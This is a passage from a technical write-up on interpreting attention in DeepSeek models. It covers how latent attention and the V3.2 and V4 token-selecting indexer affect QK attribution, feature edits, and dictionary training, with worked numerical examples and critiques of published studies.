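Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ W_Oʰ W_UVʰ W_D xⱼ / rⱼ

which is linear in the residual stream once the attention weights and rⱼ are constants. Anthropic's researchers expected their method to extend to all the common architectures they knew of, and for MLA the algebra bears this out.

The scores are easier to interpret in one respect than those of a model with ordinary RoPE, because the matrix Mʰ is the same at every distance. In the earlier example, a pair of features contributed 4 to the score at distance zero, 3.5 at five tokens and −1.7 at twenty. Suppose that in an MLA head, 2.5 of the 4 comes from the content term and 1.5 from the position term, with the same rotation of 0.1 radians per token. The pair then contributes about 3.8 at five tokens and 1.9 at twenty, and at least 1 at any distance.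 A researcher can report one fixed number for the content term and a curve over distance for the position term.

The division also helps with long texts. DeepSeek-AI trained the model on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then extended it to 32,000 and 128,000 in two short phases of 1,000 steps each. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek-AI applied YaRN, a method for stretching RoPE, only to the shared rotary key. The content term has no rotary setting to adjust, although its weights could still change a little during the extra training.

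However, the "content" and "position" routes can each carry both kinds of feature. The rotary key is computed from the same residual stream as the latent vector, so it can differ between "Sally" and a comma at the same place in the text. Earlier layers may also have written a positional feature such as "first sentence" to the stream, and W_D can copy it into the latent vector, so a large content term doesn't prove that a head ignores position.

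Holding rⱼ constant hides the same kind of effect as it did for the normalised keys in Gemma 3, but here the effect reaches the content keys and values of all 128 heads. Suppose a feature at the key token adds a component to the latent vector that is perpendicular to the rest and just as large. Every other feature's contribution to that token's content key and value then falls by 29 percent in every head, even where the up-projections map the new component to zero.

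### One head loses nothing, but all heads share 512 dimensions

Compressing 7,168 numbers into 512 doesn't necessarily blur or simplify what a head can match, because it doesn't lower the maximum rank of the head's matrix Mʰ. The rank is the number of independent directions the head can compare. Mʰ is a product of four matrices, and its narrowest point is the head's own key of 128 numbers, so its rank can be as high as 128, the same as for a standard head with 128-number queries and keys. The position term can add up to 64 more, so a V3 head can compare as many as 192 directions at a given distance. The OV circuit can also have a rank of 128, as in a standard head.

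The limit applies to all the heads together. Their content keys contain 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per token, all computed from the same 512. Four heads could each use a separate set of 128 dimensions of the latent vector for their keys, but a fifth would have to overlap with them. The heads in a standard layer of the same width could together read every direction of the residual stream, whereas in V3 at least 6,592 of the stream's 7,168 dimensions at a key token have no direct effect on what any head in that layer attends to or copies.

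This lets a researcher rule features out by checking two matrices per layer instead of 128 pairs. If a feature's decoder vector gives zero when multiplied by both W_D and W_KR, none of the 128 heads in that layer can read the feature from an earlier token. In practice most products will be small rather than zero, so the researcher would still need a threshold.

DeepSeek-AI reported that MLA outperformed standard attention, which surprised Wang and Kantarcioglu because low-rank matrices hold less information. They suspect that the separate rotary key is responsible and note that nobody has reported an experiment to isolate its effect. By the rank count, a single head need not lose information, and the rotary part gives it extra dimensions for matching queries to keys. That fits their suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Measuring how much each term contributes to the score difference between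 competing tokens would show how heavily trained heads rely on the rotary part.

### What an edit to the latent vector changes

An edit to the latent vector in V3 affects the content keys and values of all 128 heads, whereas an edit to a shared key in Qwen2.5-7B affects seven heads. A researcher who wants to know why one head attends to a token therefore has to choose carefully where to remove a feature.

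| Feature removed at the key token from | Heads affected | Content term | Position term | Copied value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The residual stream entering attention | 128 | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| The latent vector | 128 | Changes | Same | Changes |
| The latent vector, for keys only | 128 | Changes | Same | Same |
| One head's content key | 1 | Changes | Same | Same |

Only the first of the four edits also changes the queries at that token. The last edit is closest to the Aunt Sally experiment, in which researchers changed features only where chosen heads read them. A full version of that test on V3 would also remove the feature from the rotary key as those heads read it.

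Editing the latent vector is still a useful first test. If removing a feature from it leaves the model's answer unchanged, the answer probably doesn't depend on the layer reading that feature from the latent vector, although another head or a later layer might be compensating. If the answer changes, the researcher can use the later rows of the table to find out whether the keys matter and, if so, in which heads.

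The latent vector ties matching to copying less closely than the combined keys and values in Gemma 4's global layers do. Suppose one latent number marks an aunt's name and another marks the word "Sally". One head's key up-projection could use only the first number and its value up-projection only the second, while another head does the reverse. Setting the first number to zero would then change both where the first head attends and what the second head copies, even though each head uses separate numbers for matching and copying.

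How easy the narrower edits are depends on the software. If the program computes every head's key, the researcher can change just one of them. A program that uses the Absorb operation never creates these keys, so the researcher has to subtract the feature's contribution from the head's score instead. Changing the query would also affect the scores of other tokens, because the head compares the same query with all of them.

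In V3, editing the latent vector directly changes the keys and values in only one layer, because each layer computes a new latent vector. The edit affects later layers only through what the edited layer writes to the residual stream. *KVPath* (2026) proposes a variant called ResMLA, in which the first layer creates a latent vector and each later layer adds a small update to it. Editing that vector would also change the keys and values in every later layer. Explaining a key would also require including the updates from every layer up to that point.

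### Rewriting grouped-query attention as latent attention

Comparing MLA with GQA shows which of these difficulties come from compression and which from mixing the heads' information. MLA can reproduce any GQA layer with a cache of the same size. *TransMLA* places the keys and values of all groups side by side in one long vector, which serves as the latent vector. Each query head gets an up-projection with an identity matrix in the block for its own group and zeros everywhere else. This up-projection picks out the right key or value, so the output doesn't change.

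For Qwen2.5-7B, the latent vector of one layer would have four key blocks and four value blocks. Every attention score and every table of feature pairs would stay the same, and an edit to one key block would still affect seven heads. V3's latent vector has no such blocks. Its up-projections can combine all 512 numbers in any way, so keys and values for different heads can overlap. This overlap results from training and makes explanations harder to test. A researcher could measure it from the weights.

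With RoPE, the rewriting is exact only in the absorbed form, with the rotation applied to the whole merged key. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) points out that this intermediate form is not equivalent to DeepSeek's MLA, because the two handle RoPE differently.

To get a real MLA model with a smaller cache, *TransMLA* has to approximate. It first rotates the key dimensions across heads to move most of the positional information into the dimensions of a single head. It keeps RoPE in that head and removes it from the others. Finally, it compresses the remaining keys together with the values by keeping only their strongest directions. Without retraining, this reduced LLaMA-2-7B's cache by 68.75 percent and lowered its average performance on six benchmarks by 1.65 percent. When the cache was reduced by 93 percent, the model needed further training on 6 billion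 tokens to recover most of its performance.

*GQLA* (2026) changes one step of this conversion by keeping one set of up-projections per group, whereas *TransMLA* copies them to every query head. All heads in a group therefore still share the same key, so a researcher can keep using the methods for shared keys.

These conversions could also provide two models that differ mainly in their attention, which the comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5 lacked. A researcher could compute QK attributions for a Qwen model, convert it, and check which feature pairs still explain the same heads. Nobody appears to have tried this. The experiment would show whether compression disturbs existing mechanisms, but not which mechanisms a model develops when trained with MLA from the start.

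### Five induction heads in one layer

The only detailed study of MLA's internal workings so far, *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026), uses a very small model trained with MLA from the start. The model has 114 million parameters, 24 layers with 8 heads each, a residual stream of 512 numbers and a latent vector of 128. The researchers trained it on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Their equations give each head its own rotary key, whereas the heads in V3 share one.

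S and colleagues classified all 192 heads by their attention on 50 passages of 64 tokens. Five were induction heads, all in layer 12. The researchers contrast this with earlier research on standard transformers, which found induction heads spread over several layers. They suggest that the shared latent vector concentrates these heads in one layer, because both their keys and their values must come from it.

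This argument has some merit. An induction head needs keys that contain the previous token. If a layer has to use part of a small latent vector to store that information, several heads can share it without taking up more space. Five heads are also unlikely to be in the same layer by chance. But S and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train a matching model with standard attention, which might have shown the same cluster. They also trained only one MLA model, and a different random initialization might have given a different result.

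The heads are also fairly weak examples. Their induction scores range from 0.194 to 0.250, so on average they give the expected token at most a quarter of their attention. The best previous-token heads in the same model score above 0.94 on a separate previous-token measure. The induction scores come from ordinary stories, where attending to other tokens may be useful, so a test on repeated random tokens might give higher scores. Without that test, we can't tell whether these heads mainly do induction.

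### Does the latent vector leave out position?

To find out what the latent vector contains, S and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property from a vector. They trained one set on the latent vector and another on the full residual stream, and compared the accuracy. These are the results for layer 12:

| Property | Latent vector | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
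| Whether the token is a character | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position in the text (16 ranges) | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

The latent vector keeps about half of the position information that a linear probe can find in the residual stream. From the latent vector, the probe identifies the correct one of 16 position ranges 21.7 percent of the time, about three and a half times the 6.25 percent expected by chance. With roughly 2,560 validation tokens, random variation can't explain a gap of that size. The probe's accuracy is 15 percentage points above chance for the latent vector and 31 for the residual stream. These results don't support S and colleagues' conclusion that the latent vector is a "pure content representation" from which position can be read only at near-chance level.

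The residual stream contained little positional information to begin with. RoPE doesn't write positions into it, so even the probe on the full stream was wrong most of the time. Some of the information may also come from content, because children's stories tend to open and close with similar phrases. Even then, a head could use those phrases to favour the beginning of a text. For QK attribution, it is safer to assume that the content term can carry some positional preferences.

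The result for characters also needs a baseline, because the table doesn't give the share of tokens that are characters. If it were about 5 percent, a probe that always answered "no" would be right about 95 percent of the time. The study also lacks a comparison with a random projection to 128 numbers, which would show how much of the preserved information is due to training.

S and colleagues probed for the current token and the next one, but not the previous one. A probe for the previous token would have been especially useful, because that is the token an induction head has to match. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence about which part of the latent vector the induction heads use.

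### How much of the latent vector the small model uses

S and colleagues also estimated how many of the 128 latent dimensions each layer uses. They applied a singular value decomposition to the down-projection matrix and counted the directions needed to reach 99 percent of the sum of its squared singular values. The count averaged 58.8, or 46 percent of the total, and ranged from 44 in layer 6 to 88 in layer 15. At a threshold of 90 percent, 17 directions were enough on average. They conclude that the latent vector is larger than it needs to be.

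This measure uses only the weights. A direction with a small singular value can still matter if the residual stream varies strongly along it, or if the up-projections amplify it. A more direct test would remove such directions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. S and colleagues suggest smaller latent vectors for some layers but didn't run this test.

The finding would also be hard to apply to V3, which compresses its keys and values more heavily. In the small model, 8 heads with 48 content-key numbers each derive all 384 from a latent vector of 128 numbers, a ratio of 3 to 1. In V3 the ratio is 32 to 1. V3's latent vector is also only about 7 percent as wide as its residual stream, compared with 25 percent in the small model. Both differences make overlap between heads more likely in V3.

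S and colleagues looked for the layer whose latent vector matters most. They added noise to the embeddings of three early tokens and measured how much the direction of each layer's latent vector changed. They multiplied all the changes by the resulting drop in the probability of the correct next token. Layer 15 scored highest, and they call it a "semantic hub", partly because it also had the highest effective rank.

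S and colleagues describe this measure as correlational. The drop in probability is one number per trial and multiplies every layer equally, so it can give some trials more weight but can't show that the change in one layer did more damage than the change in another. The match with effective rank is also weak, since layer 7 had the second-highest rank, 85, and the lowest score. Testing whether layer 15 matters would require running the model on the noisy text, restoring the original latent vector in that layer, and checking whether the prediction recovers. They leave this to future work.

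### Dictionaries for DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2

Nobody appears to have published transcoders, attribution graphs or QK attributions for an MLA model, whether from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi series or the GLM series. The closest work is a pair of SAEs that Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with the same attention design and parameter count (671 billion) as V3. Goodfire trained one on general reasoning and the other on mathematics, and found features for behaviours such as backtracking. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) presents them as the first SAEs for a model of that size.

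According to the settings in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* repository, the mathematics dictionary takes an input of 7,168 numbers, the width of the residual stream, so it was not trained on the 512-number latent vector. It has 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 features, of which 128 are active at a time. The repository's name suggests that the dictionary belongs to layer 37.

This may be enough for a first QK attribution. The dictionary describes the residual stream at both the query and the key position, so a researcher could split the score of each of the 128 heads in the next attention layer into 128 × 128 = 16,384 feature pairs, plus bias and error terms. The researcher couldn't compute head loadings, which need a second dictionary after that layer, or trace the features further back.

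Goodfire's experiments with R1 also show that testing such an attribution by changing features can mislead. Steering R1 failed from the first token of its response and worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". When Goodfire strengthened some features further, R1 returned to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. So an intervention that has no effect at one strength doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

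Goodfire also reports attention sinks near the end of that opening phrase, rather than at the start of the response, where they would normally expect them. But they identified these tokens by their unusually high average activation, not by how much attention the tokens receive. QK attribution on the neighbouring layer could show whether heads attend to these tokens and which features attract that attention.

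Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, another large model with MLA, to explore the model's concepts and steer it mid-reasoning. Size alone therefore no longer prevents training dictionaries for such models. Transcoders would be harder, as in gpt-oss, because all but the first three MLPs in V3 are mixtures of smaller networks (256 routed and one shared).

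Some work on models with "DeepSeek" in their names doesn't concern MLA. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses attribution graphs to trace hesitation in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to about 2.4 percent of its adapter features. That model is Qwen fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and it keeps Qwen's grouped-query attention. OpenMOSS's *Llama Scope R1* provides SAEs for a distilled Llama model, which doesn't use MLA either.

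### A dictionary for the latent vector

The latent vector itself would be a natural place to train a dictionary, although nobody seems to have done so. As *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) notes, a head's content score depends only on the residual stream at the query position and the stored latent vector. Suppose an SAE rewrites the latent vector as

cⱼ = Σₙ bₙ(j) dₙ + bias + error

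where bₙ(j) is the activation of latent feature n and dₙ its decoder vector. If gʰᵢ = (W_UKʰ)ᵀ qʰᵢ is the head's absorbed query, the content score becomes

Σₙ bₙ(j) (gʰᵢ · dₙ) + a bias term + an error term

With a hundred active features, this list has a hundred terms instead of 10,000, because it doesn't split the query into features. It shows which of a token's features contributed to the head's attention score, but not which query features they matched. To find those, the researcher would still need query-side features, from either the residual stream or the query latent.

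One dictionary per layer would serve the keys and values of all 128 heads. With the same 28,672 features as Goodfire's SAE, its encoder and decoder would have about 29 million weights, compared with 411 million for a dictionary on the residual stream. Covering all 61 layers would take 1.8 billion weights instead of 25 billion.

Such a dictionary could help separate matching from copying before any experiment. For each latent feature, a researcher could calculate how strongly each head's key up-projection and value up-projection respond to dₙ. A feature that many heads use in their keys and none in their values would mainly direct attention. If most features served both purposes in many heads, explanations of single heads would be harder to test, because almost any edit to the latent vector would have side effects.

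Training a latent dictionary well may require changing the usual objective. An SAE minimises squared error, which favours directions where the vector is large, while the heads may depend on smaller ones. *TransMLA* found a similar problem when compressing keys and values together. The keys were so much larger than the values that the compression kept the keys' main directions and lost information from the values, until the method rescaled the two to similar sizes. A latent dictionary could instead be trained to minimise error after the up-projections, where it affects the heads.

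The latent vector does not include the rotary key, so the dictionary would leave out the position term unless it also covered the rotary key's 64 numbers before rotation.

The 114-million-parameter model would be a practical place to start, since S and colleagues have released their code and ran all their analyses on a single graphics card. A dictionary for layer 12 could show whether the five induction heads match features for the previous token, and whether they all use the same ones.

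## DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4: selecting tokens before attending to them

DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps V3's latent attention, in which all heads compute their keys and values from one compressed vector per token, but its heads no longer attend to the whole text. A small component called the lightning indexer first scores every earlier token, and the heads attend only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. Unlike a sliding window, which excludes tokens by distance alone, the indexer selects tokens based on the content of the text, so an explanation of attention must also cover how they were selected.

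### How the indexer works

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the indexer's score for a query position i and an earlier position j:

Iᵢⱼ = Σₕ wʰᵢ · ReLU(q̂ʰᵢ · k̂ⱼ)

Here q̂ʰᵢ is the query of indexer head h, and k̂ⱼ is a key that all the indexer heads share. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The model computes the weight wʰᵢ, a single number, from the residual stream at the query position, so a head's influence can vary greatly between queries.

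As Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain in *MISA*, V3.2 has 64 indexer heads per layer, and all 128 main heads in the layer share one selected set of tokens. Each layer's own indexer makes a separate selection.

DeepSeek-AI added the indexer to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, in two stages. In the first stage, they trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps while the main heads still used full attention. At each query position, they summed the attention weights across all the main heads and normalised the result to get each earlier token's share of the layer's attention. They trained the indexer to minimise the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between these shares and the softmax of its scores.

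The second stage ran for 15,000 steps with token selection switched on. The indexer still learned only from the main heads' attention, now restricted to the selected tokens, and the rest of the model learned only from predicting the next token.

If the indexer ranked tokens exactly by their share of the layer's total attention, it would always select a token that receives more than 6.25 percent of any one head's attention, even if the other 127 heads ignored it. Such a token has more than 1/2,048 of the total, and fewer than 2,048 tokens can have that much. When the indexer does exclude such a token, it has failed to imitate the main heads. The second stage does little to correct these failures, because excluded tokens don't appear in the shares the indexer learns from.

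### What the main heads' tables leave out

A frozen-attention graph needs no change, because unselected tokens simply have an attention weight of zero, like tokens outside a sliding window.

QK attribution still works for comparing two selected tokens. For an unselected token, a researcher can calculate a main head's score and split it into contributions from feature pairs, but some contributions may be large even though the token's attention weight is zero. The weight is zero because of the indexer's scores, which this attribution doesn't include.

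Letting gradients flow through the attention weights wouldn't help, because a small change in an indexer score affects the output only if it changes which tokens are selected. The gradient of the output with respect to that score is therefore zero almost everywhere.

### Splitting an indexer score

The product q̂ʰᵢ · k̂ⱼ is bilinear in the two residual streams, like an ordinary attention score. The ReLU and the query-dependent weights prevent the total from being a plain sum of feature pairs. To get such a sum, a researcher has to hold two things fixed: the weights, and a switch gʰᵢⱼ for each indexer head, which is 1 if the product is positive and 0 if it isn't. Leaving aside normalisation and rotation, the score is then

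Iᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ [Σₕ wʰᵢ gʰᵢⱼ (Ŵ_Qʰ)ᵀ Ŵ_K] xⱼ

where Ŵ_Qʰ and Ŵ_K are the matrices that produce the indexer's queries and keys.

Freezing each quantity hides some effects. Suppose two feature pairs contribute 2 and −3 to a head's product. The total is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and both pairs get a contribution of zero. Yet removing the second pair would raise the head's output to 2.

Freezing the weights leaves out the query features that determine how much each head counts. A researcher can recover them with a second list, which holds the ReLU outputs fixed and splits each weight into contributions from query features. Each list adds up to the whole score, so adding the two together would count the score twice. Splitting the weights and the products at once would produce a term for each combination of two query features and one key feature. With a hundred active features per position, that makes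 a million terms, compared with 10,000 for pairs of one query feature and one key feature.

Some of the 64 heads may not need a table. Zhou and colleagues used an estimate that takes little compute to pick 8 heads for each query, and still recovered more than 92 percent of the tokens that the full indexer selects. They also claim that each head specialises in a pattern such as recency or syntactic role, but the overlap between selected sets doesn't test that claim.

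### Comparing with the last token admitted

Whether the indexer selects a token depends on the cutoff as well as the token's own score, so even a complete table for that token doesn't explain why it was selected or excluded. The model selects token j if its score Iᵢⱼ is at least τᵢ, the k-th highest score at query position i. An explanation therefore has to compare an excluded token with the lowest-scoring selected one, and a selected token with the highest-scoring excluded one.

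In an invented example, k is 2 and the text has four earlier tokens. Two indexer heads have weights of 1 and 0.5. The last two columns describe one main head.

| Token | Indexer head 1, product | Indexer head 2, product | Indexer score | Main head's score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 4 | −1 | 4 | 3 | 0.88 |
| "Paris" | −1 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.12 |
| "Sally" | 2 | −3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
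| comma | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The selection reduces the main head's attention to "Sally" from 86 percent to zero, and no table for the main head can show why.

The lowest-scoring token selected is "Paris". Compared with it, "Sally" scores 2 higher on indexer head 1 and 3 lower on indexer head 2, so it misses the cutoff by 1 because of head 2. Comparing "Sally" with the top-ranked token, "Mary", would wrongly blame head 1, which accounts for the whole 2-point gap between them. "Sally" didn't need to outscore "Mary" to be selected, only "Paris".

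The example also shows how abruptly a selection can change. If a query feature lowered the weight of indexer head 2 from 0.5 to 0.34, "Paris" would score 2.04 and stay selected. At 0.33 it would score 1.98, "Sally" would replace it, and the main head's attention to "Sally" would jump from 0 to 88 percent. V3.2's indexer can run with 8-bit numbers, so a researcher who recalculates its scores more precisely may get a slightly different selection when tokens are this close to the cutoff.

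### Testing a selection

Removing a feature from the residual stream at a key token can change the token's indexer score as well as its keys and values in the main heads. A researcher can separate these effects with two runs. In the first, they remove the feature only from the main heads' input and keep the recorded token selection. In the second, they remove it only from the indexer's input and let the selection change.

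The second run has a side effect, because each token that drops out is replaced by another. Adding "Sally" to the selected set without removing "Paris" is a cleaner test of how much attention the main head would give "Sally". In that test, the head gives "Sally" 87 percent of its attention.

Testing any of this requires a prompt longer than 2,048 tokens. On prompts up to that length, the indexer selects every earlier token, so V3.2 attends to all of them, as V3 does. Most of the prompts in earlier sections, such as the ten-token one about Dallas, are far below that limit. At 100,000 tokens, each layer's heads can attend to only about 2 percent of the text.

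One workaround is to lower k to, say, 5 and use a short prompt. The model never trained with so few selected tokens, so its behaviour might be atypical, but the experiment could show which features the indexer responds to.

V3.1-Terminus can also be compared fairly closely with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the first model with the indexer. DeepSeek-AI reports that the two perform about as well as each other and had the same post-training strategy. If both give the same answer on a long prompt, a researcher could check whether the older model's heads relied on tokens that the newer one excludes. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the newer model was also trained on 944 billion more tokens.

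### Four tokens in one entry

DeepSeek-V4 makes it less clear what "the key position" refers to, because it merges neighbouring tokens before selecting anything. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its two models, Flash and Pro, alternate two kinds of layer. One merges every 4 tokens into an entry and uses an indexer to select among the entries. The other merges every 128 tokens into an entry and attends to all the entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 21 layers of the first kind and 20 of the second in V4-Flash, plus two that use only a sliding window.

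| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per selectable entry | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Entries selected | 2,048 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Text length at which selection begins to exclude tokens | 2,048 | about 2,048 | about 4,096 |
| Tokens per entry in the other layers | – | 128 | 128 |
| Additional window of unmerged tokens | None | 128 | 128 |

In the layers with an indexer, an entry actually draws on eight tokens, the four in its own block and the four before them. Each token supplies a candidate vector of 512 numbers, cⱼ, which is linear in its residual stream. The model then takes a weighted average separately for each of the 512 numbers:

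entry = Σⱼ Sⱼ ⊙ cⱼ

The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication, and the eight weights in S add up to one for each coordinate. Every token contributes to two entries, its own block's and the next block's, with a different candidate vector for each. The finished entry is both key and value for all the heads, much like the shared vector in Gemma 4's global layers.

If we hold the merging weights and the entry's normalisation denominator fixed, both the attention score and the copied content divide exactly among the eight tokens. The part of the score that belongs to token j is the query's dot product with Sⱼ ⊙ cⱼ, divided by the denominator, and it can be split further into feature pairs. Here is an invented entry with only two tokens and two numbers, leaving out normalisation:

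| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt", candidate | 4 | 1 |
| "Aunt", merging weight | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| "Sally", candidate | 1 | 5 |
| "Sally", merging weight | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Merged entry | 3.25 | 4.2 |

Suppose a head's query is (1, 0) and its output matrix uses only the second number. "Aunt" contributes 3 of the 3.25 in the attention score, while "Sally" contributes 4 of the 4.2 that the head copies. The head therefore attends to this entry mostly because of "Aunt" but copies mostly from "Sally". The attention pattern has only one weight for the entry, so a graph that treated the entry as a single position would not show this difference.

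The merging weights need their own explanation, but it is fairly simple. They come from a softmax over scores, each of which is linear in a token's residual stream, plus a learned bias for the token's position in the block. The logarithm of the ratio of two tokens' weights is therefore a difference of two sums over single features rather than pairs of features. The weights don't depend on the query, so one explanation holds for every later token that attends to the entry. But each entry has 512 sets of weights to explain, one for each number in the entry.

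V4's indexer scores merged keys, which the model produces in a separate merging step. A token could therefore dominate the indexer's key for a block but contribute little to the entry that the heads read.

Unlike selection, merging can affect short prompts. At the last token of the ten-token Dallas prompt, heads in the layers with an indexer can attend to two merged entries as well as all the tokens in the window. A nearby token can reach the same head by up to three routes, one through the window and two through merged entries, so an edge in the graph has to be the sum of the contributions from each route. In the layers that merge 128 tokens, a prompt of fewer than 128 tokens has no merged entries. On long texts, heads in those layers can't attend individually to tokens outside the window.

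V4 also replaces the single residual stream with four parallel streams, which the model mixes between layers using coefficients computed from the streams themselves. A frozen graph would have to record these coefficients as well, and a step along the residual stream would no longer leave a feature unchanged.

### Selections made in an earlier layer

The indexer still has to score the whole text, which takes up most of an attention layer's time when the text is very long. In *LongCat Sparse Attention*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the indexer at 61 percent of a layer's time with 128,000 tokens and 90 percent with a million. *IndexCache* (2026) and other designs therefore let layers reuse an earlier layer's selection.

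*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tested such reuse on V3.2. When one layer in four kept its own indexer, scores on three long-context benchmarks fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points, drops that could be due to chance. When only one layer in 32 kept its own, the LongBench v2 score fell by almost 30 points. Nearby layers can apparently share a selection without much harm, so one explanation might cover several layers. However, equal benchmark scores wouldn't show that the layers would have chosen the same tokens.

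In DeepSeek-AI's next model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), some layers reuse both the merged entries and the selection from an earlier layer, while others reuse the entries but score them again. In the upper half of the network, the layers that score again consider only a pool of candidates. The first layer there with a full indexer builds this pool by ranking blocks of positions by the highest score in each. For example, 2,048 blocks of 8 positions give a pool of 16,384 positions, from which each later indexer selects 512.

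An explanation of why a head in layer 30 ignored a token may therefore have to start about ten layers lower. If the token's block was left out of the pool, the researcher compares the highest score in that block with the highest score in the last block admitted. If the block was in the pool, the researcher compares the token's entry with the last entry the later indexer selected. A token can also enter the pool only because a neighbour scored well.

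Some changes in V4.1-Flash make attribution easier. Each token now contributes to only one merged entry, and the model computes the indexer's key from that entry instead of merging the tokens a second time.

### One case study of an indexer

Several other large models select tokens this way. Zhou and colleagues ran their experiments on GLM-5 as well as V3.2, and Meituan uses a variant in LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes an indexer that selects whole blocks of tokens by the largest query-key product in each. That product is bilinear, so splitting it into feature pairs should be simpler than for V3.2 once a researcher knows which token produced the maximum.

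No published study appears to split an indexer's scores into features or test a selection by intervention. The closest is a case study by Zan and colleagues, who developed LongCat's variant. They gave a model a text of about 6,000 tokens containing 78 lines that each paired a random key with a random value, then asked for the value of one key. In layer 26, the model selected an average of 58 percent of the tokens in the requested key's line across the tokens of the question, compared with 22 percent for the average line. Within the requested key's line, it selected the key and the value more often than the other tokens.

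This is some evidence that the indexer finds relevant tokens, but it comes from one example. The question also repeats the key exactly, so the indexer could have found the right line just by matching identical tokens. Zan and colleagues didn't test whether the answer depends on the selection, for instance by removing the right line from the selected set.

Zan and colleagues also compared the selected set with the 2,048 tokens that would receive the most attention if the heads could attend to everything. In the four layers they examined, the two sets overlapped by only 56 to 66 percent, yet the selected tokens accounted for 95 to 98 percent of the attention. They conclude that the selection captures the few tokens that matter most.

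The indexer accounts for only part of that, because LongCat's variant always includes the first 16 tokens and the latest 1,024. These fixed tokens fill about half of the 2,048 places and include the attention sink and the nearby tokens, where attention concentrates anyway. They may also explain some of the low overlap. The percentages also average over heads, so in a layer with 128 heads, five could lose all their attention and the average would fall by only 4 points. A fairer test of the indexer would leave out the fixed tokens and report each head separately.

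Such tests would take much less compute on a smaller model. *Dynamic Sparse Attention* (2026) describes adding a lightning indexer to four Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and training it while keeping the original weights frozen. Because those weights don't change, a researcher could run the same model with and without the selection and attribute any difference to the excluded tokens. Dictionaries trained on the original model would also be a reasonable starting point for splitting the indexer's scores.
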